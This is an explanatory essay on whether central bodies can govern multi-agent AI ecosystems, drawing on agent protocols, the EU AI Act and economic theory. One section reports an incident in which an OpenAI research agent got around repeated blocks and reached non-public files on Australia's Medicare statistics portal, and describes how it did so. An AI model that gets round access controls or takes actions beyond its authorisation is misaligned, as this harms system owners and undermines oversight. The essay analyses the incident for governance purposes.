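# Critiques of centralised governance for multi-agent AI ecosystems

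## What is being governed, and what "centralised" means

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it carry out a task over many steps, such as booking travel or repairing code, instead of answering a single question. Many firms and private users now run agents, and these agents have begun to interact by requesting prices, passing on documents or handing over parts of a job. A group of agents that interact in this way, usually for more than one owner, is a multi-agent ecosystem. Someone has to decide what the agents may do, check what they did and step in when something goes wrong, and under centralised governance one body does all of this.

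Critics hold that no central body can govern agents that differ in owner, model and purpose. They argue that its rules are too rigid for such a mixed population and that it cannot hold the right parties to account. This complaint combines at least five separate claims: that a governor's authority stops at the boundary between owners, that it lacks knowledge of local circumstances, that it cannot keep up with the volume of activity, that a large governor has too little reason to serve its members, and that nobody can attribute a joint outcome to one party. Any of these could be true while the others are false. Defenders of central oversight mainly reply that one authority can hold everyone to the same standard.

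### Agents and the protocols between them

What separates an agent from ordinary use of a language model is a loop, according to Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department. The model plans a next step, acts through its tools, observes the result and goes round again. A harness, the software that runs the loop, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. A scaffold adds particular tools, memory or services. Without the loop there is no agent on this definition, however capable the model. (Words such as "plans" describe patterns of output here. Reid's team attach no claim about understanding or intent to them.)

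Two agents form a system as soon as one can affect what the other does or knows. This can happen through a direct message or through a calendar they both edit, so a governor who reads every message may still miss some links.

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to arrange a conference trip with a flight that lands before the opening session, three nights near the venue, and a fixed budget. The assistant deals with an airline's agent for the seat and a hotel marketplace's agent for the room, and a payment agent from a fourth firm transfers the money. Each agent has its own principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The principals want different things, since the traveller wants a cheap room while the marketplace wants its commission.

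These four agents are heterogeneous, meaning they can differ in owner, underlying model, purpose, software and legal jurisdiction. Agents can differ in some of these ways but not others. The airline and the marketplace may well rent the same model, since Reid and colleagues expect firms that deal with each other to draw on the same few commercial providers, often without knowing it. A flaw in that model would then affect both at once, with no common owner to fix it. Conversely, a single company can control agents that run on five different models. The critique depends mostly on differences in ownership.

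It is unclear how common such a trip is. Ruan and Zhang wrote in *AgentCity* (April 2026) that agents "already actively collaborate across organizational boundaries". Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, found much less of this by mid-2026. Firms rarely connected agents deliberately, and their customer-facing agents mostly followed narrow scripts, often with only one agent active at a time. The consultation is the better evidence, though they thank only ten people for it. They also found that consumers' own agents, built with open-ended software such as OpenClaw, had started to appear as "users" of company services. The trip is best read as slightly ahead of ordinary practice.

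Agents from four firms need a shared technical format, or protocol, for finding and messaging one another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Under Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), a server offers prompt templates, data the model can read and functions it can run, and a client inside the agent's application accesses them. Developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The July 2026 version aligned authorisation with the identity systems companies already run. It also dropped sessions, so each request now carries everything the server needs to process it (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026).

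The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent give work to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects. An Agent Card describes an agent's skills and how to reach it, a Task is a unit of work with a state, a Message carries content, and an Artifact is what the task produces. In the flight example, the traveller's assistant fetches the card from a fixed address on the airline's site, opens a task and follows it from "submitted" to "working". If the airline's agent needs a passport number, the task moves to "input required". The final artifact is the ticket. The airline's agent may be searching the seat inventory through MCP, but the assistant can't see this because A2A hides the other agent's tools, memory, model and plan. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, consider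 this attractive to companies, which can cooperate without exposing their systems, but also a drawback because it makes errors harder to diagnose and liability harder to assign.

Neither protocol governs agents' conduct. The MCP specification requires a user's explicit consent before any tool runs, but adds that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The July 2026 text retains that sentence. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined five protocols and found that none provided for voting, a record of dissent or escalation to a human. Both MCP and A2A now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation. The foundation manages the protocols' versions, conformance to them and changes to them, so it is not a central governor of the agents that use them. It can settle what a valid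 booking request looks like, but whether the airline's agent lied about the last available seat is outside its remit.

### Three different centres

Centralised governance means that one body sets and enforces the rules and monitors compliance. Writers use the term for bodies that otherwise have little in common.

The smallest is an orchestrator, a controlling agent or program inside one system that assigns work to other agents and checks what they return. Commercial coding products already use orchestrators to start worker agents on parallel sub-tasks. An orchestrator has power over the workers because one firm owns the whole system and can read each worker's output, rewrite its instructions and shut it down mid-task.

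A platform or registry works across firms, setting the terms on which other people's agents or tools may take part. Its main sanction is to shut them out. Anthropic, for example, has a directory of over 950 MCP servers, to which outside developers can submit their own. Payment networks are moving into the same position. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026 revision) records agent-payment protocols from Visa, Mastercard and Stripe. Participants in a platform have agreed to its terms and can leave, though they lose something by doing so.

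A public regulator can legally bind firms that never agreed to its rules, as the European Union does through its AI Act. But a regulator deals with companies rather than individual agents, and it usually acts long after the event.

In the trip example, an orchestrator could govern everything only if one travel company owned all four agents. The marketplace governs the hotel leg. A regulator could impose rules on all four owners if they fall within its jurisdiction, but it would not see the messages as they passed. The orchestrator, marketplace and regulator can also operate at the same time. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), a research manifesto, calls for governance at five levels, from the individual agent up to the ecosystem.

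So evidence about one centre does not automatically apply to another, and a claim that "centralised governance fails" is hard to assess unless it specifies which centre. If an experiment shows that a controlling agent slows down its workers because each result has to wait for approval, that counts against orchestrators of that design. The finding does not obviously apply to a regulator, which doesn't approve individual bookings. Similarly, slow legislation is not evidence about a marketplace that can change its terms overnight. Some findings do apply to more than one centre because the same mechanism operates in each, but anyone who argues this has to show that the mechanism is the same.

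### Tiers of governance and the practices they strain

Reid and colleagues instead classify deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, and trust depends on knowing where each came from. Under federated governance, several organisations follow one set of rules, which they negotiate or accept from a mediating party. Each still controls its own agents but can no longer control the whole system unilaterally. In open environments, no central body governs the interaction. Agents distrust each other by default and verify what they can, and they share only the rules that participants adopt voluntarily. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, meaning that there are several independent centres of authority and none ranks above the others.

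Orchestrators belong to the singular tier, and a platform typically mediates a federated one. The regulator does not belong to a single tier, because its law applies at all of them. An "open" environment has no governing body for the agents' dealings, but contract and consumer law still apply.

The trip shows why the word "minimum" matters. The assistant and the hotel agent share the marketplace's terms, and the payment agent works under a payment network's rules, so both links are federated. But the assistant found the airline's agent on the open web and shares only a message format with it, and that one link puts the whole trip in the open tier. An organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there, regardless of its technical skill, as the airline did when it let unknown assistants book seats.

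Suppose the traveller lands a day late and finds that the hotel has given the room away. This strains four ordinary governance practices, and Reid and colleagues build their analysis around them.

- Attribution assigns causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents and principals whose actions produced it. The assistant may have misread a date, or the airline's agent may have moved the booking. Each firm's logs end at its own edge, and some failures arise from the interaction itself, with no single faulty step to find.
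- Authorisation ensures that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal. If the assistant started a helper agent to compare fares, the helper should have received only part of the assistant's permissions.
- Oversight keeps agents' activity visible to people who can interpret it and intervene. More agents mean more messages, and agents act faster than people read.
- Evaluation establishes whether a system is fit for purpose, before launch and afterwards. The airline can test its own agent thoroughly and never once test it in this foursome.

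### Flexibility and accountability

The critique depends on the idea of flexibility, which critics seldom define. It covers both variation, the ability to apply different rules to different participants at the same time, and revision, the ability to change rules as circumstances change. A governor can have one without the other. A hotel marketplace might rewrite its terms every week and still impose the same terms on a family guesthouse and an international chain. A critic who calls central rules "rigid" may mean that they don't vary between participants or that they are hard to change, and these problems have different remedies.

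Accountability is harder to define because the word describes two relationships. The first links each agent to its owner. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for every agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails that constrain it. The agent cannot fill that role because the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit has no effect on software. The second links the governor to the governed. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) call a group accountable when its leader does at least as well by treating members fairly as by exploiting one of them and risking that member's departure.

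Evidence that owners are accountable for their agents does not show that the governing body is accountable to its participants, or vice versa. A marketplace could trace every booking to a named firm and still raise its commission on hotels that had nowhere else to sell. A small cooperative might answer closely to its members but not know whose agent made a false booking.

### How the critique is usually argued

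Most papers that make the critique state it in the introduction and then build an alternative. A typical example is Li, Cai and Bai's *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems* (2026), which is set in health care, where a clinic's agent, a wearable-device firm's agent and a simulation agent work together on a patient's risk assessment. They write that centralised coordination "creates single points of failure, reduces institutional autonomy, and limits transparency". (A single point of failure is a component whose breakdown or capture stops or corrupts the whole system.) They then test a blockchain design that checks each agent's credentials before admitting it. The design rejected all eleven kinds of attack they tried, including expired credentials and false claims of capability, while a baseline that only registers agents' addresses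 accepted all eleven. The experiment did not include a central server running the same credential checks, which would presumably have stopped the same attacks. The results therefore support checking credentials but don't show whether the checker should be central.

Ruan and Zhang argue that popular frameworks for building agent teams, such as AutoGen and CrewAI, assume that one organisation owns every agent, writes the rules and can inspect everything. Those controls don't work on the open internet, where nobody can write instructions into the prompt of another company's agent. This argument is hard to fault when applied to orchestrators, but the numbers that accompany it are weaker support. The survival rate of below 54 per cent for the best agents sharing a limited resource comes from a simulation that their own comparison table lists as having no governance mechanism, so it measures ungoverned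 agents. Their pre-registered experiment, with 50 to 1,000 agents, concerns their own proposal, in which agents legislate through code on a blockchain and every agent traces back to a human owner. In their conclusion, they still treat the outcome as conditional.

A survey, *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), starts from nearly the opposite premise. It attributes a "governance void" in open agent networks to the lack of a central orchestrator, and concludes that these networks need distributed ledgers. The argument leaves open whether a platform or a regulator could fill the void instead, since the absence of a centre doesn't show that one would fail.

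For regulators, the evidence is mostly legal analysis. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU AI Act, which attaches duties to narrowly defined roles, falls short where agents interact, because governing interacting agents requires information about the whole ecosystem that no single actor can obtain alone. This is a reason to doubt the Act as it stands, but also a reason to give some central body the power to collect that information.

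Unlike the others, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues test a version of the critique. They use a formal model to derive the group size above which one member's threat to leave no longer restrains a self-interested leader. They then run ten simulations, each with 30 language-model agents that can stay independent, join a leader or become one. Several competing groups formed repeatedly, but none of the arrangements was stable. The study tests the governor's accountability to its members, so it does not address whether anyone can trace a bad booking to its source. Its leaders are most like platforms, because members join them by choice and can leave. By contrast, an airline can avoid the AI Act only by leaving the European market, and an orchestrator's workers cannot leave at all.

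## Authority stops at the boundary between owners

A firm governs its own agent by writing its instructions, deciding which tools and accounts it may use, and logging what it does. The firm can do this only because it runs the software or pays someone else to run it. When the traveller's assistant asks the airline's agent for a seat, the assistant's maker has none of these controls over the airline's agent. The assistant can only send messages, and the airline decides how its agent treats them.

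The airline is in the same position towards the assistant, and so is every other firm involved in the trip. Critics infer that nobody can govern the whole system. Ruan and Zhang write that on the open internet, no single party has "the authority or ability to impose rules on the collective".

However, someone can have authority over an agent without being able to control it directly. A court may order an airline to change what its agent tells customers, although no judge can log in to the airline's servers. A hacker may be able to make the same change without any right to do so. The argument shows that one firm cannot directly control another firm's agent. The conclusion that nobody but its owner can have authority over that agent requires the further premise that such authority comes only from ownership.

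That premise holds more or less by definition for an orchestrator, which works inside one firm's system. For platforms and regulators, experiments provide little evidence either way. Ruan and Zhang compare their design with ten earlier systems for groups of agents. In each of the ten, a single party owns every agent, so none can show a governor failing among several owners.

Owners also have only partial control over their own agents, less than the argument suggests, and very little over agents that belong to others. Ruan and Zhang themselves cite a security benchmark on which attacks against agents succeeded up to 84.3 per cent of the time, and they count this among the failures of single-owner settings.

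### How much one owner can see

Ruan and Zhang also propose a measure of how far an owner's view extends. They treat the software behind a task as a graph, in which the points are services (small programs that each do one job) and the lines are the connections between them. A principal's inspectability is the share of those connections that the principal can see:

inspectability = visible connections ÷ all connections

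They call the remainder, one minus inspectability, the Implementation Gap.

Suppose the trip booking involves 40 connections. Of these, 35 lie inside one of the four firms, like the link between the airline's agent and its seat inventory, and five run between firms. Each firm sees its own internal connections and any that it shares with another firm. On these hypothetical figures, the four views look like this:

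| Firm | Internal connections | Shared connections | Visible, out of 40 | Inspectability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's maker | 10 | 4 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Airline | 9 | 2 | 11 | 0.275 | 0.725 |
| Hotel marketplace | 11 | 2 | 13 | 0.325 | 0.675 |
| Payment firm | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.175 | 0.825 |

(The shared column adds up to ten because two firms see each shared connection.)

An ecosystem can also have too many connections to inspect. Their number grows with the number of services multiplied by the average number of links from each, and Ruan and Zhang think that people cannot check them all once that product far exceeds a thousand. A firm that owned everything would have the same trouble. But anyone could check 40 connections in an afternoon, so volume does not explain the gaps in the table. The assistant's maker has a gap of 0.65 because 26 of the connections belong to other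 people, and it cannot discover them however hard it tries.

However, each of the 40 connections is visible to at least one firm, so the four firms together can see the whole trip, but no one is entitled to collect the information from all of them.

The measure gives every connection equal weight, which is a weakness when the evidence of a problem is on only one of them. If the airline's agent lies about the last available seat, the evidence is on the connection between the agent and the inventory. An investigator who could see the other 39 connections would score 0.975 and still miss the lie. Visibility also doesn't give control, so a traveller who could watch the hotel give their room away would still lose it.

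Ruan and Zhang propose recording every connection on a public blockchain, so that any principal can reconstruct the full graph and inspectability rises to 1. The record would show that the airline's agent has a link to the inventory, but not what the inventory returned. They acknowledge this and say that checking the inside of a service would require further hardware safeguards. The record would also cover only firms that use the blockchain, so somebody would still have to persuade or oblige the airline to join.

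### What the protocols leave out

If owners cannot control one another's agents, the protocols that the agents share seem a natural place for common rules. In a June 2026 study, Kang and Diponegoro scored five protocols on six requirements for a self-governing community of agents. Besides MCP and A2A, they scored the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which structures negotiation between agents; the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which routes messages without a central registry; and ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain that records agents' identities and reputations. A protocol supports a requirement if its specification defines everything needed to meet it, and gets a "partial" if its specification defines only some of what is needed.

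| Requirement | MCP | A2A | ACP | ANP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership: admitting and removing participants, giving them roles | absent | partial | partial | absent | partial |
| Deliberation: structured argument with challenge and response | absent | absent | partial | absent | absent |
| Voting: combining preferences, with a quorum and rounds | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
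| Dissent: keeping minority positions in the decision | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Human escalation: conditions for passing a decision to a person | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Audit: a tamper-evident log from which others can reconstruct the decision | partial | absent | absent | absent | partial |

No protocol fully supports any requirement. Of the 30 combinations of protocol and requirement, six are rated partial and 24 absent. Even the partial ratings reflect limited support. A2A is rated partial for membership because developers can list Agent Cards in a directory, but it has no procedure for admitting an agent to a group or expelling it. ACP lets two parties make, reject and counter proposals, but that falls short of a group reasoning together. MCP's partial rating for audit was based partly on its sessions, which the July 2026 version removed.

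The matrix is indirect evidence about ownership. The six requirements concern collective decisions, and the study's worked example is a single enterprise that wants five agents to judge whether a system design complies with its rules. The matrix would have the same empty cells if the enterprise owned all five agents. The membership and audit requirements are most relevant to the boundary between owners, because expulsion is one of the few sanctions available against someone else's agent, and a log that nobody can secretly alter lets an outsider check what the agent did. These two requirements account for five of the six partial marks.

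When Kang and Diponegoro rate a feature "absent", they mean only that the specification does not contain it. They accept that any of the protocols could carry a vote as the content of an ordinary message. A2A's extension mechanism could in theory hold all six requirements, but they found that nobody had used it for this. MCP would be more awkward, since every agent would have to act as both client and server. They expect that extensions could narrow the gap significantly within six to twelve months, and note that ERC-8004 incorporated reputation about six months after researchers pointed out that it was missing. They still call governance a missing layer above the protocols rather than a missing feature of them. That seems right, because a protocol can define a message that expels an agent, but a governing body still has to decide to send it and the other participants have to honour it.

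### Duties by role in the EU AI Act

A regulator does not need that cooperation. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that the Act assigns duties by role. A model provider develops a general-purpose model, a system provider turns a model into a product, and a deployer uses the product under its own authority. If the airline bought its booking agent from a software company, the laboratory that trained the underlying model is the model provider, the software company is the system provider and the airline is the deployer.

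The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, or systems for one of eight listed areas, such as justice or access to education. Booking a hotel would ordinarily fall outside these categories. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system, which leaves much of what the Act would require of agents untested.

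Tool providers fall outside all three roles. Suppose the airline's agent gets currency rates from a tool that a fifth firm maintains. The firm supplies neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system, so the Act's main duties don't apply to it, even though one wrong rate could mislead every agent that calls the tool. To govern such suppliers, the Act relies mainly on their contracts with providers of high-risk systems. The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, may draft voluntary model terms for these contracts. *Regulating AI Agents* doubts that this arrangement will produce the information exchange and technical cooperation that agents require.

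The article calls the wider difficulty a many-hands problem, in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that none has full knowledge, control or responsibility. The laboratory knows its model's weaknesses but cannot foresee what tools and permissions others will give the model. The airline knows its customers but must rely on assurances from the companies above it in the chain. It may also have a formal duty to manage a risk but lack the technical means to monitor or override the agent.

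Assigning duties by role helps with this within a single chain of suppliers. It helps much less when the airline's agent deals with the assistant, because that involves a second chain with its own laboratory, software company and deployer. Each company's duties concern its own model or system, so both chains could comply in full and still produce a wrong booking, and nobody in either chain would hold both sets of records. As a start, *Regulating AI Agents* suggests that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already supply under the Act. That would help, though files on separate products would probably contain little about what happens when the products interact.

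### The Medicare portal

One organisation's agent has already harmed another organisation's system. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In *Press conference* (2026), held on 24 September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI's research team had been using an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The agent met repeated blocks, found a way around them and reached non-public files. Albanese said investigators did not believe it had accessed personal information.

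Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found that, without an account or password, it could send instructions through the portal's public reporting page and the server would carry them out. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

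OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Much of this fits the argument about reach. Services Australia could not instruct the agent or read its logs. It could put blocks on its website and publish rules for outsiders. Its *Report a cyber security system risk* tells people who report weaknesses not to test its systems or try to access them, but such a rule does not stop an agent whose owner is not watching. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the official inquiry. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven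 cyber incident* says developers have "the greatest visibility" of how their models behave, and judges both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

The case is limited as evidence about multi-agent ecosystems because it involved only one agent and a web server. It also counts against the idea that governance works well inside the boundary. OpenAI owned the agent and held its records. It ran the model without the safeguards usual in its public products, and still took up to 54 days to document the breach. It then took another 29 days or more to tell anyone in Australia. A duty to report within three days of discovery would have removed most of the delay in reporting the breach, but would not have shortened the time taken to document it.

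The remedies under discussion act on the agent through its owner. *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (White, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures. PM&C's review recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. Australia will also create an AI safety regulator, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). According to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), ministers have accepted a further recommendation to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. Such an offence would be relevant to the first 54 days, because a company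 that risks prosecution has more reason to watch its agents while they run. But the government does not plan to introduce legislation until 2027 and has not settled what form any criminal offence would take.

The incident also shows why it matters what triggers a legal duty. Much of the reporting under the EU's AI Act happens before a product reaches the market, but this agent ran on an internal OpenAI model. California and New York instead tie heightened duties to the developer, though *Regulating AI Agents* points out that their laws cover only large developers and so could miss a capable agent from a small company.

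### Authority without ownership

Contracts routinely give people a say over property that belongs to someone else. The hotel marketplace could require every hotel that lists rooms to keep its agent's booking logs for a year and hand them over in a dispute. Each hotel would still configure its own agent, but it would be liable for breach of contract if it didn't comply. In the worked example, an agreement giving the assistant's maker access to the airline's records would add nine visible connections to the original 14 and raise inspectability from 0.35 to 0.575. But a contract binds only its parties, and agents that pick their own counterparties, as the assistant did with the airline's agent, will often deal with firms that have no agreement with the agents' owners.

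A platform can shut agents out without seeing their prompts. It can turn away any agent without a verified owner, limit how many requests an agent makes, and expel one that places false bookings. Amazon's AgentCore, a commercial service for running agents, already combines a registry with authorisation rules and an audit trail, according to Kang and Diponegoro, although it does not score agents' trustworthiness or verify what they can do. A platform can exercise this control only over its own service, and only if its barriers hold, which the Medicare portal's did not.

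Law gives the most authority over systems that others own. Under the EU's rules, national authorities can enter business premises, inspect without warning, take samples of a product and reverse-engineer them, and order its withdrawal. In some circumstances they can also ask other companies to cut off the interfaces through which customers use an AI system, which could stop an agent from working without anyone touching its owner's servers. Under a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, if a company adapts someone else's system for a high-risk purpose, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give targeted access for testing. The provider can avoid this by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system in that way. Even so, the law does provide rights to inspect another owner's system, which are unavailable according to the argument from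 ownership.

Only the lack of direct control across owners looks like a matter of principle. No rule is likely to let the assistant's maker write the airline's prompt, and few people would want one that did. Visibility would be easier to extend. The logs mostly exist, but outsiders cannot read them because no contract or law obliges the owner to share them. A2A's opacity is a design choice, and a regulator could require disclosure despite it.

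New rules would leave two problems unsolved. Owners cannot report what they have not noticed, even if they have a duty to report, as in the first 54 days of the Medicare case. A state's legal authority also ends at the edge of its jurisdiction. On the day Albanese announced the breach, he had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and was still seeking advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. PM&C's review advises the government to keep encouraging AI companies to set up research and training in Australia, partly "to maximise leverage" over them.

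That kind of leverage requires a company with offices and something to lose. Reid and colleagues found consumer-built agents using company services, and some of these agents may have only one person with a laptop behind them. A regulator would have to find that person first.

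## One set of rules and many local circumstances

Even a governor with power over every owner has to work out what to require of them. Suppose the hotel marketplace lets hotels resell a room if the guest has not arrived by midnight. That suits a chain with a night desk. A family guesthouse that locks its door at ten would want an earlier cut-off, and a hotel beside the airport would want a later one, because half its guests come off delayed flights. Each hotelier could probably write a rule that suits their own hotel better than the marketplace's rule does.

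Critics of central governance generalise from cases like this. Much of their reasoning comes from older work on economic planning, control theory and city government, and not all of it applies to AI agents.

### Knowledge on the spot

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) asked whether a single authority or many separate people should plan how an economy uses its resources. He thought the answer depended on what kind of knowledge planning requires. He allowed that a panel of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules. But planning also requires knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper earns a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and an estate agent by knowing about short-lived opportunities.

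Such people cannot simply report what they know to a central office. The office would work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, although those differences may matter for the decision. Circumstances also change daily, so instructions based on last week's reports would often be out of date. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide.

A person making a local decision still needs some information about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought that prices supply it. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and users use less of it, though hardly any of them know what happened. His case for local decisions therefore depends on both the person's own knowledge and a signal that brings them distant facts.

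### Variety and scale

W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and organisms), approached the problem through counting. His law of requisite variety, which he applied to large systems in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (reprinted 1991), is that a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to counteract. A reference article, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, gives it as an inequality:

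V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) the variety that remains in the outcomes the regulator cares about. K is buffering, the variety that the system absorbs without an active response. The terms subtract because variety is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Suppose 64 kinds of problem can affect a booking, which is a variety of 6 in base-2 logarithms. The marketplace has 8 remedies, a variety of 3, and spare rooms absorb another 1. That leaves a variety of at least 2, so guests will meet at least four different outcomes. The marketplace would need 32 remedies to guarantee the one outcome it wants, a bed for the night.

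Ashby's law sets a minimum number of responses but does not specify how many bodies should hold them, so the inequality does not prove that one rulebook cannot serve a mixed population. The marketplace could write the 32 remedies itself. It could also require hotels to keep more rooms spare, which raises K, or refuse unusual types of booking, which lowers V(D). A fourth option is to let each hotel choose its own remedy, and this is the only one that decentralises anything.

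In an essay on American cities, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) defended having many governing bodies. Reformers had complained that metropolitan areas had too many overlapping governments, and wanted to merge them into a single one, nicknamed "Gargantua". The three argued that the existing pattern, which they called polycentric, was defensible because public problems come in different sizes. A city of three million people may be the wrong body to plan a local playground, and Gargantua might take two or three years to approve a pavement that the residents were willing to pay for.

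But some problems are too big for small governments. Pasadena suffered severe smog and could do little about it, because the air it needed to control extended far beyond its borders. Control moved to county districts, and then increasingly to the state of California. On this reasoning, a hotel should set its own cut-off for late arrivals, but a much larger body should deal with a flaw in a model that thousands of hotels rent.

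The essay also separates choosing a service from producing it. Lakewood, which became a city in 1954, bought its municipal services from Los Angeles County instead of setting up its own departments. The county sold policing in units of one continuously patrolling car, so a city could decide how much it wanted without running a police force. Similarly, hotels could choose their own cancellation rules and share one service for checking agents' identities. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren wrote that "no a priori judgment can be made" about whether many governments do better than one, and that the answer depends on how well the separate units cooperate and settle conflicts.

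### Recent versions of the argument

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) uses Hayek's ideas to oppose laws written specifically for AI. Dickinson argues that legislatures cannot gather the local and fast-changing information that detailed rules require, so they end up guessing how the technology will develop. These guesses are hard to correct because the regulated industry comes to shape the rules meant to constrain it (capture) and because the procedures for changing a rule become so burdensome that agencies stop trying (ossification).

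Dickinson's remedy is old and general law, such as the law of contract and fraud. The same few rules would apply to everyone, and judges would deal with the local facts case by case. Critics of central agent governance usually want each group of participants to write its own rules instead, and Hayek's argument can support either approach.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the idea that knowledge is dispersed to explain why many cheap, specialised agents may serve people's needs better than one large model. They also write that "centralised oversight may not be possible", but they base this on the difficulty of tracking accountability among many contributors, not on dispersed knowledge. Their proposal would place agents in a controlled market with human checks on actions that affect the real world, and somebody would have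 to run the market's vetted gateways to outside data and decide what passes through them.

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) gives the clearest version of the claim that many rule-makers find workable rules faster than one. If a hundred hotels each try a different cut-off, they test a hundred rules at once, while a central authority tends to stay with a rule it already knows. Harré defines the value of a rule as its benefit to performance minus the cost of running it. Rules that participants develop themselves often cost less to run because participants watch one another and need no separate inspectorate.

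Once one hotel finds a good rule, the other ninety-nine still have to notice and copy it. Harré accepts that this takes time and can leave different groups with incompatible norms. He thinks a rapidly changing environment may favour central rules, which an authority can alter everywhere at once, and that a mixture of humans and AI agents may need both central and local rules. His comparison is theoretical and includes no experiment to measure how large these effects are. The marketplace could also combine the two approaches by letting hotels experiment and then recommending whatever worked.

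Critics add that overlapping authorities are harder to capture, since a company that wins over one of five regulators still has to face the other four. This is true if any one of the five can stop the company, but a company that can choose its regulator needs to capture only the weakest. Dickinson's discussion of capture doesn't settle this because it compares statutes with judge-made law, which a single national court system could produce. The 1961 essay describes a more modest mechanism. When neighbouring governments publish their results, residents can compare them and press the worse one to improve. Agents' owners could do the same with marketplaces if the marketplaces published useful results to compare.

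### Self-made rules in the laboratory

Elinor Ostrom, Vincent Ostrom's wife and later a Nobel laureate, supplied the main experimental evidence that groups can govern themselves. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner challenged the assumption that people cannot keep promises they are tempted to break unless an outside power enforces them. In a 1991 draft of the paper, they pointed to fishers, irrigators and herders who had set up their own agreements, monitored one another and punished cheats.

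In the experiments, groups of eight people managed a common-pool resource, which is one where whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others, as in a fishery. Each round, every participant divided tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared pool. The pool paid well at first, but the return on each token fell as the group put more in, so each person had a reason to invest more than was good for the group. Efficiency was the group's earnings from the pool relative to the most it could have earned. The experiments varied whether participants could talk and whether they could pay to fine one another.

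Ruan and Zhang, drawing on the team's 1994 book, report that efficiency rose from 37 per cent without communication to between 97 and 100 per cent with repeated communication and self-imposed sanctions. The second condition added both communication and sanctions, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. They also don't show that an outside authority would have done worse.

Ruan and Zhang also claim that people comply more with rules they made themselves than with identical rules imposed by somebody else, which would count directly against central rules. They cite two studies. One is the 1992 paper. The other, Abatayo and Lynham's *Endogenous vs. exogenous regulations in the commons* (2016), does not support the claim. Abatayo and Lynham designed their experiment so that the rules some groups chose were identical to those imposed on others, and they found no difference in how much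 the two sets of groups took from the resource.

They attribute the common belief to earlier experiments in which several things differed at once. In *Turf Wars*, for example, a fishing-rights experiment from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a US research centre, six owners ran a fishery either themselves or under an outside manager. Incomes were 23 per cent higher on average under self-management, but the self-managing groups also chose more surveillance, so the rules themselves differed as well as who made them.

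These results suggest that groups may gain from self-government mainly by choosing better rules, and little by becoming more willing to obey them. This supports the argument from local knowledge, since the people on the spot apparently knew how much surveillance they needed. It also weakens the view that who makes a rule matters in itself. A marketplace that learned which rule worked could impose it and, on Abatayo and Lynham's evidence, expect much the same behaviour.

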